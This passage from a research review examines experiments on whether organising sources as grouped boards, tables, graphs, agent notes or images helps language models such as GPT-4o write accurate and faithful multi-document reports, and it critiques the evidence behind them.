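| Only the 23 relevant documents | 45.5% | 38% | 19% | 47% | 67% |
| The 23, grouped by plot | 65.2% | 60% | 77% | 53% | 73% |
| Grouped, with highlights | 68.9% | 75% | 70% | 47% | 75% |
| Grouped, with notes | 69.1% | 70% | 88% | 47% | 72% |
| Grouped, with links | 62.6% | 60% | 72% | 52% | 68% |
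| Grouped, with group labels | 75.9% | 72% | 19% | 100% | 95% |
| Grouped, with labels, highlights and notes | 84.2% | 92% | 24% | 100% | 96% |

Tang and colleagues give no significance tests, but the main difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance. The worst of the ten runs in the last row scored 74.2%, while most runs with the documents alone scored between 25% and 42%. Smaller differences are less certain. Adding links to the grouped documents lowered the average from 65.2% to 62.6%, which is less than one point out of 33 and could easily be chance. The researchers left the links out of the final prompt after this result, so the 84.2% comes from a combination they chose partly by looking at the same data.

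They had also tried several ways of writing the groups into the prompt, and found that GPT-4o did best when the full text of each document appeared inside its group. They don't give scores for the alternatives. A list of groups with document numbers, followed by the documents, would contain the same information. If GPT-4o did worse with such a list, the two versions were informationally but not computationally equivalent for the model, even though neither used pictures.

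### Where the points came from

The four categories reproduce the totals if "what" covers everything on the 33-point list except the people, the time and the places:

total = (12 × who + 5 × when + 6 × where + 10 × what) / 33

For the grouped documents this gives (7.2 + 3.9 + 3.2 + 7.3) / 33 = 65%. The same weights are used to calculate the points gained or lost at each step from the plain documents to the best prompt. The figures are rounded, so some rows and columns don't add up exactly.

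| Step | Who | When | Where | What | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the irrelevant documents | +2.2 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Group the rest by plot | +2.6 | +2.9 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +6.5 |
| Label the groups | +1.4 | −2.9 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.6 |
| Add highlights and notes | +2.4 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.1 | +2.8 |
| All four steps | +8.6 | −0.2 | +4.0 | +4.0 | +16.5 |

Much of the gain from labels, highlights and notes came from answers already on the board. The highlights and notes identified the participants and the coordinator, and the researchers told GPT-4o to add details about the highlighted words to its report. The sample report has sections on the New York Stock Exchange, Boston Harbor and "Atlanta Amtrak", so the labels probably named all three targets. Names and places account for 18 of the 33 points, and GPT-4o earned about 17 of those 18 with the full prompt.

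Copying can't explain the first two steps, which added about ten points before GPT-4o had any labels, highlights or notes. Grouping is the more interesting step because the same 23 documents appear with and without it. But nearly half of the gain from grouping came from the date and time of the attack, and that part disappeared when labels were added.

The "when" score fell from 77% with grouping to 19% with labels. One average from ten runs could be noise, but GPT-4o averaged 77% on this category across the four prompts with groups and no labels, and about 22% across the two with labels. Tang and colleagues do not explain the drop. The sample report dates the attack to 29 April, possibly because a section about the train led the model to the date of the train reservations and away from the message about 30 April. That would fit the guidance prediction, with headings steering the model. But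 it can't fully explain the low scores, since the 23 documents without any groups also scored only 19%.

For an analyst, a wrong date would be a serious failure. The full prompt produced the reports with the highest overall score in the experiment, but they earned an average of only 1.2 of the five points for date and time, or 12 points over ten runs. If the grader awarded the three points for the date all or nothing, at most four of the ten reports had the right date.

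### Help from the answer key

Filtering and grouping also reveal part of the solution, though less directly than a label does. The filter removes all 17 irrelevant documents and keeps every relevant one. The groups show how many plots there are and which documents belong to each. The groups also serve as an outline, since GPT-4o had to write a section for each sub-point. Tang and colleagues observed that without this help, GPT-4o tended to pick out separate patterns of events instead of connecting the facts into one story.

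How much a perfect filter is worth depends on how well a model could do the filtering itself. The usual measure combines *precision*, the share of selected documents that are relevant, with *recall*, the share of relevant documents selected:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a version of the Crescent with 25 relevant documents out of 41, Yousuf and colleagues got an F1 of 0.65 by clustering documents with similar text. A system in which a language model linked pieces of evidence into trees reached 0.81. If these scores refer to the relevant documents, the model's filtering was only slightly better than selecting all 41 documents, which would give a precision of 61%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.76. Tang and colleagues' filter, by contrast, has an F1 of 1 by construction.

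They acknowledge this dependence, calling the work a proof of concept and writing that the method "depends on the LLMs being given good-quality workspaces". That is reasonable for the intended use: if an analyst has already solved the case, a model that turns her board into a report in ten seconds saves her some writing. But it means the experiment tests how well GPT-4o writes up a solution, and doesn't show that a typical analyst's board would help.

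Real analysts' boards would probably be much less complete. Tang and colleagues compare their results with those of eight people who did the Crescent exercise without the answer key in an earlier study by Davidson and others. Those people averaged 19 out of 33, with scores from 11 to 29, while GPT-4o's best report scored 29.5. The scales differ slightly because Tang and colleagues replaced five points that depended on a grader's judgment with fixed criteria. More importantly, the people had to find the plots themselves, which took about an hour. GPT-4o's time of ten seconds doesn't include the work of building the board.

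An experiment could separate the value of the arrangement from the value of the hints by giving the model the same 23 documents in random order, followed by an unordered list of the participants, the coordinator and the targets. If the reports scored about 84% again, the arrangement would have added nothing to the hints. None of the 11 prompts uses this setup. Grouping also changes the order of the documents, and order alone can affect a model's accuracy, so comparing prompts with and without groups doesn't isolate the effect of grouping either.

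None of the prompts includes an image of the board or the coordinates of the cards, so the experiment can't show whether visual form helps a model. It does suggest that labelled groups in text help, at least when someone has put the right documents in them.

North and colleagues report similar results in a 2024 workshop abstract. An unnamed model's correctness score rose from 11.0 to 19.5 out of 30 when it also had the contents of a workspace, and its quality score rose from 34.2 to 49.0 out of 60. As percentages, the correctness scores are 37% and 65%, close to the 34.4% and 65.2% that Tang and colleagues found for plain and grouped documents. The two teams overlap, so these may be early figures from the same work and shouldn't count as a replication. The abstract calls the workspace "human-generated", which is true of a board built from the solution, but readers could take it to mean that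 an analyst made the board while solving the case.

### An accurate note and an unsupported sentence

None of these scores measures faithfulness to the sources. Tang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to end each report by speculating about causes and effects, which invites claims that no document supports. They note that users would have to check the reports line by line for irrelevant information and incorrect speculation.

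A smaller trial in the same paper shows how an accurate workspace can lead to an unsupported claim. The researchers took a paragraph from a published survey that sorts papers on natural language and visualisation into two categories, "user action" and "insight". They grouped the papers' abstracts under the same two names, highlighted phrases the survey had used, and added notes on details missing from the abstracts. GPT-4o then wrote a literature review from this material.

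The groups made GPT-4o's output more consistent. It sorted the papers differently across three runs at the same temperature without the groups, but kept to the two categories when it had them. That consistency would be useful to a researcher who has a plan for a review. Tang and colleagues also thought the reviews were much better with the workspace, but they based this on their own reading and gave no scores. They had built the board from the same paragraph they compared the reviews with, so some resemblance was inevitable.

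One of the notes is just "800 examples". In the review, GPT-4o wrote that the system Text-to-Viz had demonstrated its "usability with 800 examples". The survey paragraph was about training data, so the examples were presumably used to train the system, not to test its usability. GPT-4o copied the number correctly but attached it to a claim that the note doesn't support. Because the number wasn't in the abstract, a checker with only the abstracts would have had to reject even an accurate sentence about it. A workspace can add true information that the supplied documents lack, which makes it harder to decide what counts as a source.

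### Revising a report when the workspace changes

Analysts keep rearranging their material as they learn more, but Tang and colleagues' board was finished before GPT-4o received it. Several of the same researchers described ReSPIRE, which lets people alternate between working on the board and the report, in an April 2025 preprint. Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agentic Reasoning and Refinement through Semantic Interaction* that users put documents into frames, highlight words and attach notes. The software converts all this to text, and a model writes a report from it.

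ReSPIRE writes a completely new report each time. If a user highlights one more name, sentences throughout the report may change, and she has to reread everything to find out whether the name made a difference. To avoid this, Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues developed VIS-ReAct, which edits the existing report in several steps:

1. A program compares the old and new workspaces and lists the changes.
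2. A language model infers what the user wanted and writes a plan for the revision.
3. A second call to a model revises the report according to the plan, with instructions to avoid rephrasing the rest.

The researchers had first given a model both workspaces, but it could not reliably find the differences between them. A program can find those differences exactly, so here again moving work out of the model helped more than presenting the same work differently.

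They tested the method with GPT-4o mini on 35 pairs of workspaces, each built around ten Crescent documents. Except in a few control pairs, they made specific changes between the two workspaces, such as adding three highlights or renaming a group. For comparison, they also tested a simpler version, VIS-Act, which revises the report from the list of changes without first inferring the user's intention.

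| | New report each time | VIS-Act | VIS-ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paragraphs revised: precision | 0.752 | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| Right paragraphs revised: recall | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.831 |
| Right paragraphs revised: F1 | 0.858 | 0.782 | 0.887 |
| "Semantic fidelity": precision | 0.348 | 0.582 | 0.558 |
| "Semantic fidelity": recall | 0.694 | 0.526 | 0.684 |
| "Semantic fidelity": F1 | 0.463 | 0.553 | 0.614 |

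*Semantic fidelity* means following the user's edits. Its precision is the share of edited sentences in the report that relate to a change in the workspace, and its recall is the share of workspace changes that show up in the report. The researchers matched sentences to changes by looking for shared names, places and similar elements. If a user added a note with the wrong date and the model copied it into the report, the revision would count as faithful even if every document contradicted that date.

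Fidelity rose from 0.463 to 0.614 entirely because VIS-ReAct made fewer unrelated edits. Recall was slightly lower than when the model started from scratch, and almost a third of the users' changes still had no visible effect on the report. Fewer unrelated edits could help with faithfulness indirectly, since a user who has checked a paragraph against the documents doesn't have to recheck it if it stays the same, but nobody measured whether this happens. The edited reports became messy as additions piled up, and Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues found that reports written in one go were shorter and easier to read.

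### Fourteen people steering a report

Tang, Tahmid and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Prompting*, built the same idea into a complete system, S-PRISM, which shows users the intentions the model has inferred and marks what it has changed. Their technical evaluation also uses 35 workspace pairs, and its scores match those of VIS-ReAct to three decimal places. The two papers therefore report the same evaluation, so *Semantic Prompting* adds no independent evidence on this point.

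The second paper adds a user study in which fourteen people, most of them experienced in writing reports from several sources, used S-PRISM on a 55-inch screen for about 90 minutes. In the first part, they worked through four guided tasks with the Crescent. The tasks were to get four groups into the report, then nine keywords, then five insights about particular groups, and finally two insights about the whole case. A program searched the reports for the required content, and a score of 100% meant that a report met all of its task's requirements.

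Scores rose steadily to nearly 100% with S-PRISM. For comparison, the researchers later had the same model write new reports from each participant's workspace. These reports did not improve consistently, and their scores varied widely in the last task. One left out four of the nine keywords, all of which the participant had included with S-PRISM.

This comparison favours S-PRISM because its users could see what was missing and add notes until the report was right, while nobody corrected the new reports. Some of the notes were also replies to S-PRISM's mistakes. One participant wrote that a keyword "is missing in the generated paragraph", which would be of little use to a model that had no earlier paragraph.

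The failures are more informative about spatial form. Three participants got fewer of the keywords into their reports because they assumed that words highlighted inside a frame would appear in that frame's section. S-PRISM passes highlights to the model without their position, so the model treated them as points to emphasise anywhere in the report. Six others got around the same limitation by writing notes to specify where the keywords should go. The conversion to text had dropped information that people had put into the layout. This is a reason to preserve the layout when converting a workspace, although labelling each highlight with its position would probably work as well as using an image.

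In the last task, two participants reorganised their groups while adding insights about the whole case. The model focused on the new structure and left out some of the smaller changes. Some parts of a richer workspace can therefore draw the model's attention away from others, which the load prediction doesn't account for.

Thirteen of the 14 participants found S-PRISM effective for revising reports, and their confidence in it was high, but neither result shows that the documents supported what it wrote. In an example about Yellowstone National Park, the topic of the second part of the study, a user highlighted "wolves" and added a note that wolves had returned to the park. S-PRISM inserted this fact and added that it had "significantly impacted the ecosystem and visitor experience". The note doesn't mention these effects. One of the documents may well mention them, but the sentence has no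 citation, although a sentence about black bears in the same set of examples does. The researchers had told the model to list document numbers for important names and keywords, which makes it easy to find where a name came from but doesn't show that the claim containing it is supported.

### Describing the layout in words

*Context-Aware Explanations for Spatialized Document Layouts* (Liu, North and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, CAPE, that does give the model the documents' positions. CAPE starts from a map on which each document is a point, and detects clusters, outliers and documents that lie between clusters. It then prompts GPT-4o with summaries of the documents and a description of their positions, neighbours and surrounding regions. This text description preserves some of the relations that a plain list of groups leaves out.

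In a user study, people judged the resulting explanations more helpful for understanding the layout than keywords or explanations based on content alone. This is unsurprising, because an explanation of why a document sits between two clusters has to mention the clusters. The result shows that GPT-4o can use a verbal description of a layout, but the study did not test whether the description makes a report on the documents more correct or better supported.

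### Boards made without the answer key

Other researchers have built tools in which people arrange real material before a model writes. In *HiPaper* (2026), a user selects papers, adjusts the groups and checks the extracted insights before the system combines them. Fourteen PhD students considered this efficient and effective, and the developers list better grounding of the final text as future work. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (Conklin, 2026) proposes a lasting workspace where people can inspect evidence, challenge explanations and choose what the model sees next. The prototype supports viewing and navigation, and Conklin presents the rest as a research agenda.

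No one appears to have published a repeat of the 11-prompt experiment using boards that analysts made while still working on the case, which would show how much of the gain remains when the filter misses documents and some groups are wrong. There also seems to be no published repeat on a newer model, and the result could be quite different. GPT-4o started from 34.4%, which left much room for improvement. If a model of late 2026 scored 80% from the documents alone, even a perfect board could add only 20 percentage points, compared with the 50 that GPT-4o gained.

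## Experiments in which the model organises the sources as text before answering

In these experiments, the model reads the documents, writes out extracts, a table, a graph or notes, and then answers. Researchers compare its answers with those produced without this step. The model builds the workspace itself without help from an answer key, so these experiments avoid the main problem with the Crescent board.

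An improvement could still have three causes. The extracts may contain less irrelevant text than the documents, writing them gives the model more tokens to compute with, and the structure itself may help. Only the third is a reason to prefer a table or graph to a plain list. To separate the three, researchers would have to compare a structured workspace with both an unstructured list of the same facts and ordinary written reasoning of the same length. None of the experiments below makes both comparisons, but several come close to making one of them.

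### Selecting evidence before writing

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, had Google's Gemini choose its evidence before writing, in three steps:

1. The model copies out the passages it wants to use. A program looks for each one in the documents and discards any it cannot find.
2. The model sorts the passages into ordered groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
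3. It writes each sentence from its own group, taking account of the sentences before it.

The groups form a small workspace, and each group is also the citation for its sentence. For the human evaluation, Slobodkin and colleagues used a version that combines the second and third steps. They compared it with Gemini citing whole documents as it wrote.

| | Cites whole documents | Selects passages first |
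|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions: sentences their citations fully support | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Summaries: sentences their citations fully support | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Answers: average time to check | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Summaries: average time to check | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |

Selecting passages before writing improved support for answers but reduced it for summaries. However, the comparison puts selected passages at a disadvantage, because a sentence passes only if its own citation supports it. In the question-answering task, the selected passages averaged 48 tokens per sentence, compared with 2,153 for whole documents, so a sentence could fail because its evidence was just outside the passage. About 42% of the 109 sentences that failed had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected passage or in an adjacent one.

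The experiment doesn't show whether selection reduces unsupported claims compared with answering directly. Slobodkin and colleagues tested Gemini without citations, but measured only the quality of its text. Selecting first raised the overlap with reference answers from 33.1 to 38.6 for questions and hardly changed it for summaries (19.0 and 19.5).

*GenerationPrograms* (2025) uses an automatic checker to compare summaries with their source documents. Summaries made of copied passages were the most faithful, and freely written ones were closest to the reference answers. Extracting passages and then rewriting them was about as faithful as copying, and produced text closer to the reference answers than copying did. This is expected, because exact extracts are fully supported by the source before they are rewritten.

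But models don't always quote exactly. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a test in which models drew up special-education plans from ten interviews and quoted the parents' concerns. 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotes appeared word for word in the transcript, compared with only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's and 40.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Ignoring punctuation raised both of the lower figures to 59.4%. The instructions asked for the parents' own words but didn't say that quotes had to be exact, so some of the quotes that didn't match may be accurate paraphrases.

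Software can prevent invented quotes. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that forces the model to copy a continuous stretch of the source whenever it extracts a quote, so every quote is exact. The answers were no less correct than with an earlier method that often produced invented quotes.

An exact quote can still come from the wrong passage or document. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), one Qwen model's score for citing the right passage rose from 6.2 to 24.2, while its score for citing the right documents fell from 58.1 to 49.3. An analyst could therefore get better evidence for some claims but miss a report needed for others.

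Removing irrelevant text helps in some settings. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) reports that cutting the input by 19% to 53% maintained or improved performance. In *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025), two Qwen3 models picked out highlights before summarising government reports and meetings, which helped more with complex, dense documents. But *AgenticSum* (2026) found that filtering alone did not reliably improve a small Llama model's summaries of clinical notes, and that correcting the summary afterwards mattered more. That comparison measured similarity to reference summaries, so it doesn't show which step removed unsupported claims.

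### Tables, graphs and outlines

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) explicitly based their system, *StructRAG*, on research about people. They cite cognitive load theory and cognitive fit theory, the idea that people prefer different structures for different tasks, such as tables for statistics and graphs for long chains of inference.

In the system, a small model first reads the question and the title or opening sentences of each document, then chooses one of five forms: a table, a graph, an outline, an algorithm or plain extracts. A larger model, Qwen2-72B, converts each document to that form. It then splits the question into simpler ones, finds the relevant parts of the workspace for each, and combines the results into an answer.

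Li and colleagues tested this on Loong, a benchmark whose questions require information from many documents, and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100. They also ran the system with plain extracts every time, so the gain can be split into two parts.

| Length of the documents, in tokens | Direct answer | Plain extracts | Chosen structure | Gain from extracts | Further gain from structure |
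|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–50,000 | 60.1 | 65.0 | 69.4 | +4.9 | +4.5 |
| 50,000–100,000 | 45.7 | 52.2 | 61.0 | +6.5 | +8.8 |
| 100,000–200,000 | 35.9 | 53.2 | 57.9 | +17.2 | +4.7 |
| 200,000–250,000 | 28.9 | 44.2 | 51.4 | +15.3 | +7.2 |

The total gain grows with the amount of material, consistent with the load prediction. But nearly all of that growth comes from the version with plain extracts, which removes irrelevant text and also adds computation by splitting up the question. Structure adds 4.5 to 8.8 points, with no clear trend. The direct answers were also at a disadvantage on the longest sets, because the model's context window held at most 128,000 tokens. A model that could take in all the documents might gain much less.

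Structure helped only when it suited the question, which is roughly what cognitive fit theory would predict. The full system scored 60.4 overall, and the version with plain extracts scored 53.9. A badly chosen structure was worse than none. The score fell to 49.7 with tables alone, 45.3 with a form chosen at random, 33.3 with outlines alone and 22.7 with graphs alone.

Converting documents can also damage details. In seven of the comparisons, the system's answers exactly matched the reference less often than a competing method's did, even though the judge usually scored the system's answers higher. Li and colleagues attribute the mismatches to changes made during conversion. They describe $1,308,463 becoming 138463 in a table, but their picture of the table shows 1308463, so the missing zero may be a misprint. The model could still introduce such errors, because it rewrites each figure instead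 of copying it mechanically.

Converting each document separately is also risky. *Structuring the Unstructured* (2025), a review of such methods, notes that breaking up the input can lose the overall context when a structure has to span several documents. In the Crescent, a model that processed the carpet order alone would have little basis for keeping it.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *T2S-Bench & Structure-of-Thought*, tested a simpler method, telling models to list the key items in a text and the links between them before answering. This amounts to writing a mind map as text. They compared it with direct answering and ordinary chain of thought on eight tasks, including answering questions that draw on several documents and summarising reports and meetings. The table shows average scores across the tasks.

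| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Items and links first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 37.1 | 44.4 |

Chain of thought also gave the models extra tokens, but it didn't improve their average scores. On the government report task, chain of thought lowered Qwen's score from 32.0 to 25.7, whereas listing items and links raised it to 37.3. This comparison is the best evidence in these experiments that something other than more computation can improve scores.

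Wang and colleagues didn't test a plain list of key facts, so their result isn't yet evidence that links or graphs help. The benefit may have come from picking out the facts. They also didn't match the length of the two kinds of intermediate text, and their scores measure task performance, not whether the documents support each claim.

The structures that models produce are often imperfect. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave models a text and part of its diagram and asked for the rest. When given the links and asked to name the items, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 58 out of 100 for similarity to the correct names. It scored 84 when given the items and asked for the links. Scores for links fell sharply across models as diagrams grew from at most five items to between 14 and 20. A graph of all the people, places and payments in the Crescent would be even larger.

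### Graphs that find evidence and graphs that restate it

When a collection is too large for the context window, a system has to choose which parts to give the model. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) splits the documents into short passages and selects those closest in meaning to the question. This can miss evidence that is relevant only because of its connection to other evidence. A search for the carpet order may not find the report on the seller's explosives, because the two have little in common except the seller.

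Graph-based retrieval, often called GraphRAG, is meant to solve this. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes three steps: a model extracts concepts and links from the documents and joins them into a network, the system finds the parts relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. According to *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025), GraphRAG suits questions that require several connected facts, while ordinary retrieval works well for looking up separate facts quickly.

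*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) seems to support this. With Qwen2.5-7B, graph-based retrieval raised the share of correct answers from 25% to 52% on three sets of multi-step questions, but by an average of only half a percentage point on three sets of simpler ones.

However, the comparison favours the graphs. For each question set, Fan and colleagues report the best of five graph-based systems. They also built the graphs from the texts that come with the questions, while ordinary retrieval had to search a copy of Wikipedia. Finding the right passage is much easier in the smaller collection, with or without a graph.

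The results depend partly on the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in it. Fan and colleagues also report F1 scores, which penalise extra words, for four of the six sets. On F1, the graphs' advantage on multi-step questions was only 12 to 14 points, and on simpler questions they scored 11 to 12 points lower than ordinary retrieval.

Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, using the same graph in two ways. In one version, they added up to eight facts from the graph to the passages that ordinary retrieval had found, all drawn from the same sources as those passages. In the other, they used the graph to find up to two more passages and left its facts out of the prompt. The added facts mostly restate evidence the model already has, while the extra passages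 can give it new evidence.

The experiment compared four models on questions from HotpotQA, which is based on Wikipedia. "Bridge" questions require a second article that the question may not name, so the system has to find it through the first. "Comparison" questions name both subjects. The table gives averages for the four models, with 50 questions of each kind. A judge model assessed faithfulness.

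| | Ordinary retrieval | Facts from the graph added | Passages found through the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge: all necessary evidence retrieved | 22% | 22% | 46% |
| Bridge: accuracy | 48.5% | 50.5% | 65.5% |
| Bridge: faithfulness | 43.5% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Comparison: all necessary evidence retrieved | 86% | 86% | 98% |
| Comparison: accuracy | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Comparison: faithfulness | 83.5% | 72.0% | 86.0% |

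Restating the evidence as a graph barely improved accuracy, and it reduced faithfulness. Finding missing evidence improved both. Longer input can't explain the improvement, because the system also added passages for nearly all the comparison questions, and accuracy on those rose by only one point.

The table also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of faithfulness. With ordinary retrieval, the models answered nearly half the bridge questions correctly but had all the evidence for only 22%. When evidence was missing, they still got 35% right. Jonah and colleagues think the models may have remembered some of these answers from training.

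For the Crescent, the version that restates evidence is the closer comparison, since a model with all 40 reports in its context has nothing left to retrieve. The result suggests that a graph of the reports could be useless or even harmful. But Jonah and colleagues gave their models only three short passages at a time, so there was little to organise. And on questions spanning several computer science papers, the added facts raised average faithfulness from 69% to 73%. Restating might be more useful when the evidence is longer and more scattered.

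*When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026) presents a system that uses a graph to locate evidence and then has the model answer from the original passages, an approach the results above support.

### Notes kept by research agents

An *agent* can search repeatedly, using each result to decide what to look for next. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* found that an agent with a few specialised tools did better than ordinary or graph-based retrieval. Such agents often keep notes, because the full results of many searches would fill the context window. Notes also take up space, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a growing memory can leave less room for an agent's stored procedures.

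Fan and colleagues tested an agent called Search-o1, which condenses each search result into a short note before continuing. With ordinary retrieval, it scored lower than a single search on four of the six question sets. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several connected facts, accuracy fell from 21.0% to 12.6%, but on HotpotQA it rose from 19.0% to 33.8%. Search-o1 also chooses its own searches, so the notes may not have caused the losses or the gain. To isolate their effect, the experiment would need a version of Search-o1 that keeps the full results.

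An agent can answer correctly without having found enough evidence for its answer. In one of the logs, Search-o1 is asked whether the Laleli Mosque and the Esma Sultan Mansion in Istanbul are in the same neighbourhood. It plans to look up both, finds the location of the mosque, and answers "No". That is correct, but unless the printed log leaves out a step, the agent never looked up the mansion.

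Another agent, GraphSearch, breaks the question into smaller ones and checks whether it has enough evidence before answering. With ordinary retrieval, planning questions this way raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 19.0% to 38.2%. But the F1 score fell from 20.1 to 6.0, which suggests that the answers were much longer. Some of the apparent gain may come from longer answers being more likely to include the right words. In a report, longer answers would also mean more claims to check.

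### Moving the work into code

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a broader kind of aid. They asked strong models to build a *scaffold* for a weaker model, meaning the prompts, rules and code around it, without retraining it. The strong models could try out their scaffolds on 195 questions with known answers. The researchers then tested the finished scaffolds on 3,900 questions.

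The weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 49% without a scaffold. Across 57 scaffolds it averaged 76%, and with the best one it reached 91%. For some of the scaffolds, Qian and colleagues could tell which answers came entirely from code or fixed rules. Among these, scaffolds with a larger share of such answers tended to be more accurate (r = 0.72). Differences in that share account for about half the variation in their accuracy (r² ≈ 0.52).

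Requiring chain of thought made little difference. Scaffolds that required it averaged 76.5%, compared with 75.8% for the others. Accuracy was also only weakly related to the amount of code (r ≈ 0.22) and depended more on what the code did.

The correlation doesn't prove that moving work into code caused the improvement. Among the 18 scaffolds listed with these figures, all that handled more than 75% of the questions in code came from two of the strongest builders, which may also have written better prompts. Differences between builders may not explain all of the correlation, because it is also about 0.72 among the five listed scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself, though five is too few to say much.

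These results are only indirectly relevant to source documents, because all the questions test *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone believes or wants, and the scores don't measure whether a text supports a claim. Many of the questions follow a template. In one set, the answer depends on whether a character saw something change, which a program can often tell from the wording. Code and rules answered about 94% of those questions correctly, but only 36% in a set that includes free-form dialogue. Intelligence reports are much more like the dialogue. Each question also has a known answer, so the builders could see which rules worked.

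The result is most likely to carry over for narrow, checkable tasks, such as confirming that a quote exists, copying a figure without changing it, or listing every report that mentions a phone number. Code can do these, but it can't easily determine whether a payment for a carpet was really for explosives.

### Whether stronger models still gain

Qian and colleagues also had five of the strong models build scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered 76% of the questions correctly without one. Its accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 26 for GPT-5.4-mini when the same five models built the scaffolds. Almost all of Gemini's gain came from the set of questions that code could answer most easily.

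Scaffolds also lowered the average accuracy of Gemini, the stronger model, in 9 of the 20 combinations of five builders and four question sets, mostly where it had already done well. They did not lower GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy in any combination. The scaffolds seem to have interfered with answers that Gemini would have got right by itself.

Fan and colleagues found a less consistent pattern for graphs. For agents trained to search, the average advantage of graphs fell from 14.7 points with a 3-billion-parameter model to 9.8 with a 7-billion-parameter one. For Search-o1, it fell only slightly, from 7.8 with 7 billion parameters to 7.2 with 32 billion, and on MuSiQue it grew from 19.8 to 23.4. Better reasoning may not help much if the search never finds the evidence.

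None of these comparisons tests whether the strongest models of late 2026 write more faithful reports after organising their sources.

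## Experiments in which the model draws or reads a picture

The tables, graphs and notes in the previous section were all text, so those results can't show whether a visual form would have helped. Finding out requires changing the form while keeping the content the same, as Larkin and Simon's definitions imply. Researchers have run many such comparisons since 2024, mostly with chess positions, molecules and networks rather than documents.

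### The same content as text and as a picture

*IsoBench* (2024) presents the same problems in mathematics, science, algorithms and games both as pictures and as text. Claude 3 Opus scored 28.7 percentage points lower with pictures than with text, GPT-4 Turbo 18.7 points lower and Gemini Pro 14.9 points lower.

Making the two versions equivalent takes some care, as *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) explains for two of these tasks. In one, the model sees a mathematical function as a graph or a formula. IsoBench also supplies program code for each function, but models may handle code better than other text, so comparing code with graphs could measure that advantage instead. In the other, the model has to find the maximum flow between two points in a network. The drawing marks the two points by colour, which a matrix of numbers can't do, so the instructions have to identify them. An analyst's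 board raises the same problem if its colours mean something.

In *SEAM*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these difficulties by using fields that already have both a visual and a written notation, such as music, where a tune can be written as sheet music or as letters. They tested 21 models on 3,200 four-option questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the strongest models.

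| | GPT-5: text | GPT-5: image | GPT-5: both | Claude 4.1 Opus: text | Claude 4.1 Opus: image | Claude 4.1 Opus: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 80.6 | 71.8 | 79.4 |
| Chemistry | 91.0 | 75.8 | 93.3 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 94.6 |
| Music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 76.4 | 58.1 | 34.8 | 58.0 |
| Networks | 79.1 | 68.4 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 39.4 | 93.6 |
| All | 80.4 | 63.2 | 85.7 | 82.7 | 57.8 | 81.4 |

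Of these, networks of points and lines are the most like a board of linked reports, and both models read them better as a matrix than as a drawing. Tang, Jiao and colleagues found that models often invented links where the software, in dividing the image into patches, had cut near a crossing of two lines.

The form also affected which questions a model got right. GPT-5 gave the same answer to the text and image versions of a question 63% of the time. If its answers to the two versions were independent, they would match about 53% of the time at the same scores (0.804 × 0.632 for right answers, plus 0.196 × 0.368 / 3 for matching wrong ones).

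Giving GPT-5 both the text and the picture raised its overall score by 5.3 points, and all of the net gain came from networks. This is the best sign in these results that a picture can add something to equivalent text. But Claude 4.1 Opus scored 97% on networks from the matrix alone and slightly less with the drawing added, so GPT-5's gain may reflect its difficulty with matrices. When *Compose and Fuse* (2025) repeated this kind of test on IsoBench, adding the picture to the text improved scores little or not at all, and sometimes lowered them slightly.

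Euler diagrams, which do help people, draw each group as a circle, so "All A are B" becomes a small circle inside a larger one. In *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (2026), Ando and Mineshima added these diagrams to 285 short logic problems. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 84.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 68.8% to 67.0% for GPT-4o mini. The diagrams should be most useful for preventing the mistake of reading "All A are B" as "All B are A". Only 19 of the problems seem to have invited this mistake. Claude got 16 of them right without diagrams and 14 with them, and GPT-4o mini got 10 and 7. Those differences could easily be chance, and both models are old. An earlier study by Ando and others, using different models, found some benefit.

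### Has the gap closed?

How well a model reads a picture depends on what the picture contains. On SEAM, the gap between scores with text and scores with images didn't shrink from one model generation to the next. GPT-4o scored 15 points lower with images than with text, and GPT-5 scored 17 points lower. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus, the gap grew from about 10 points to 25 because the newer model had improved much more on text than on images.

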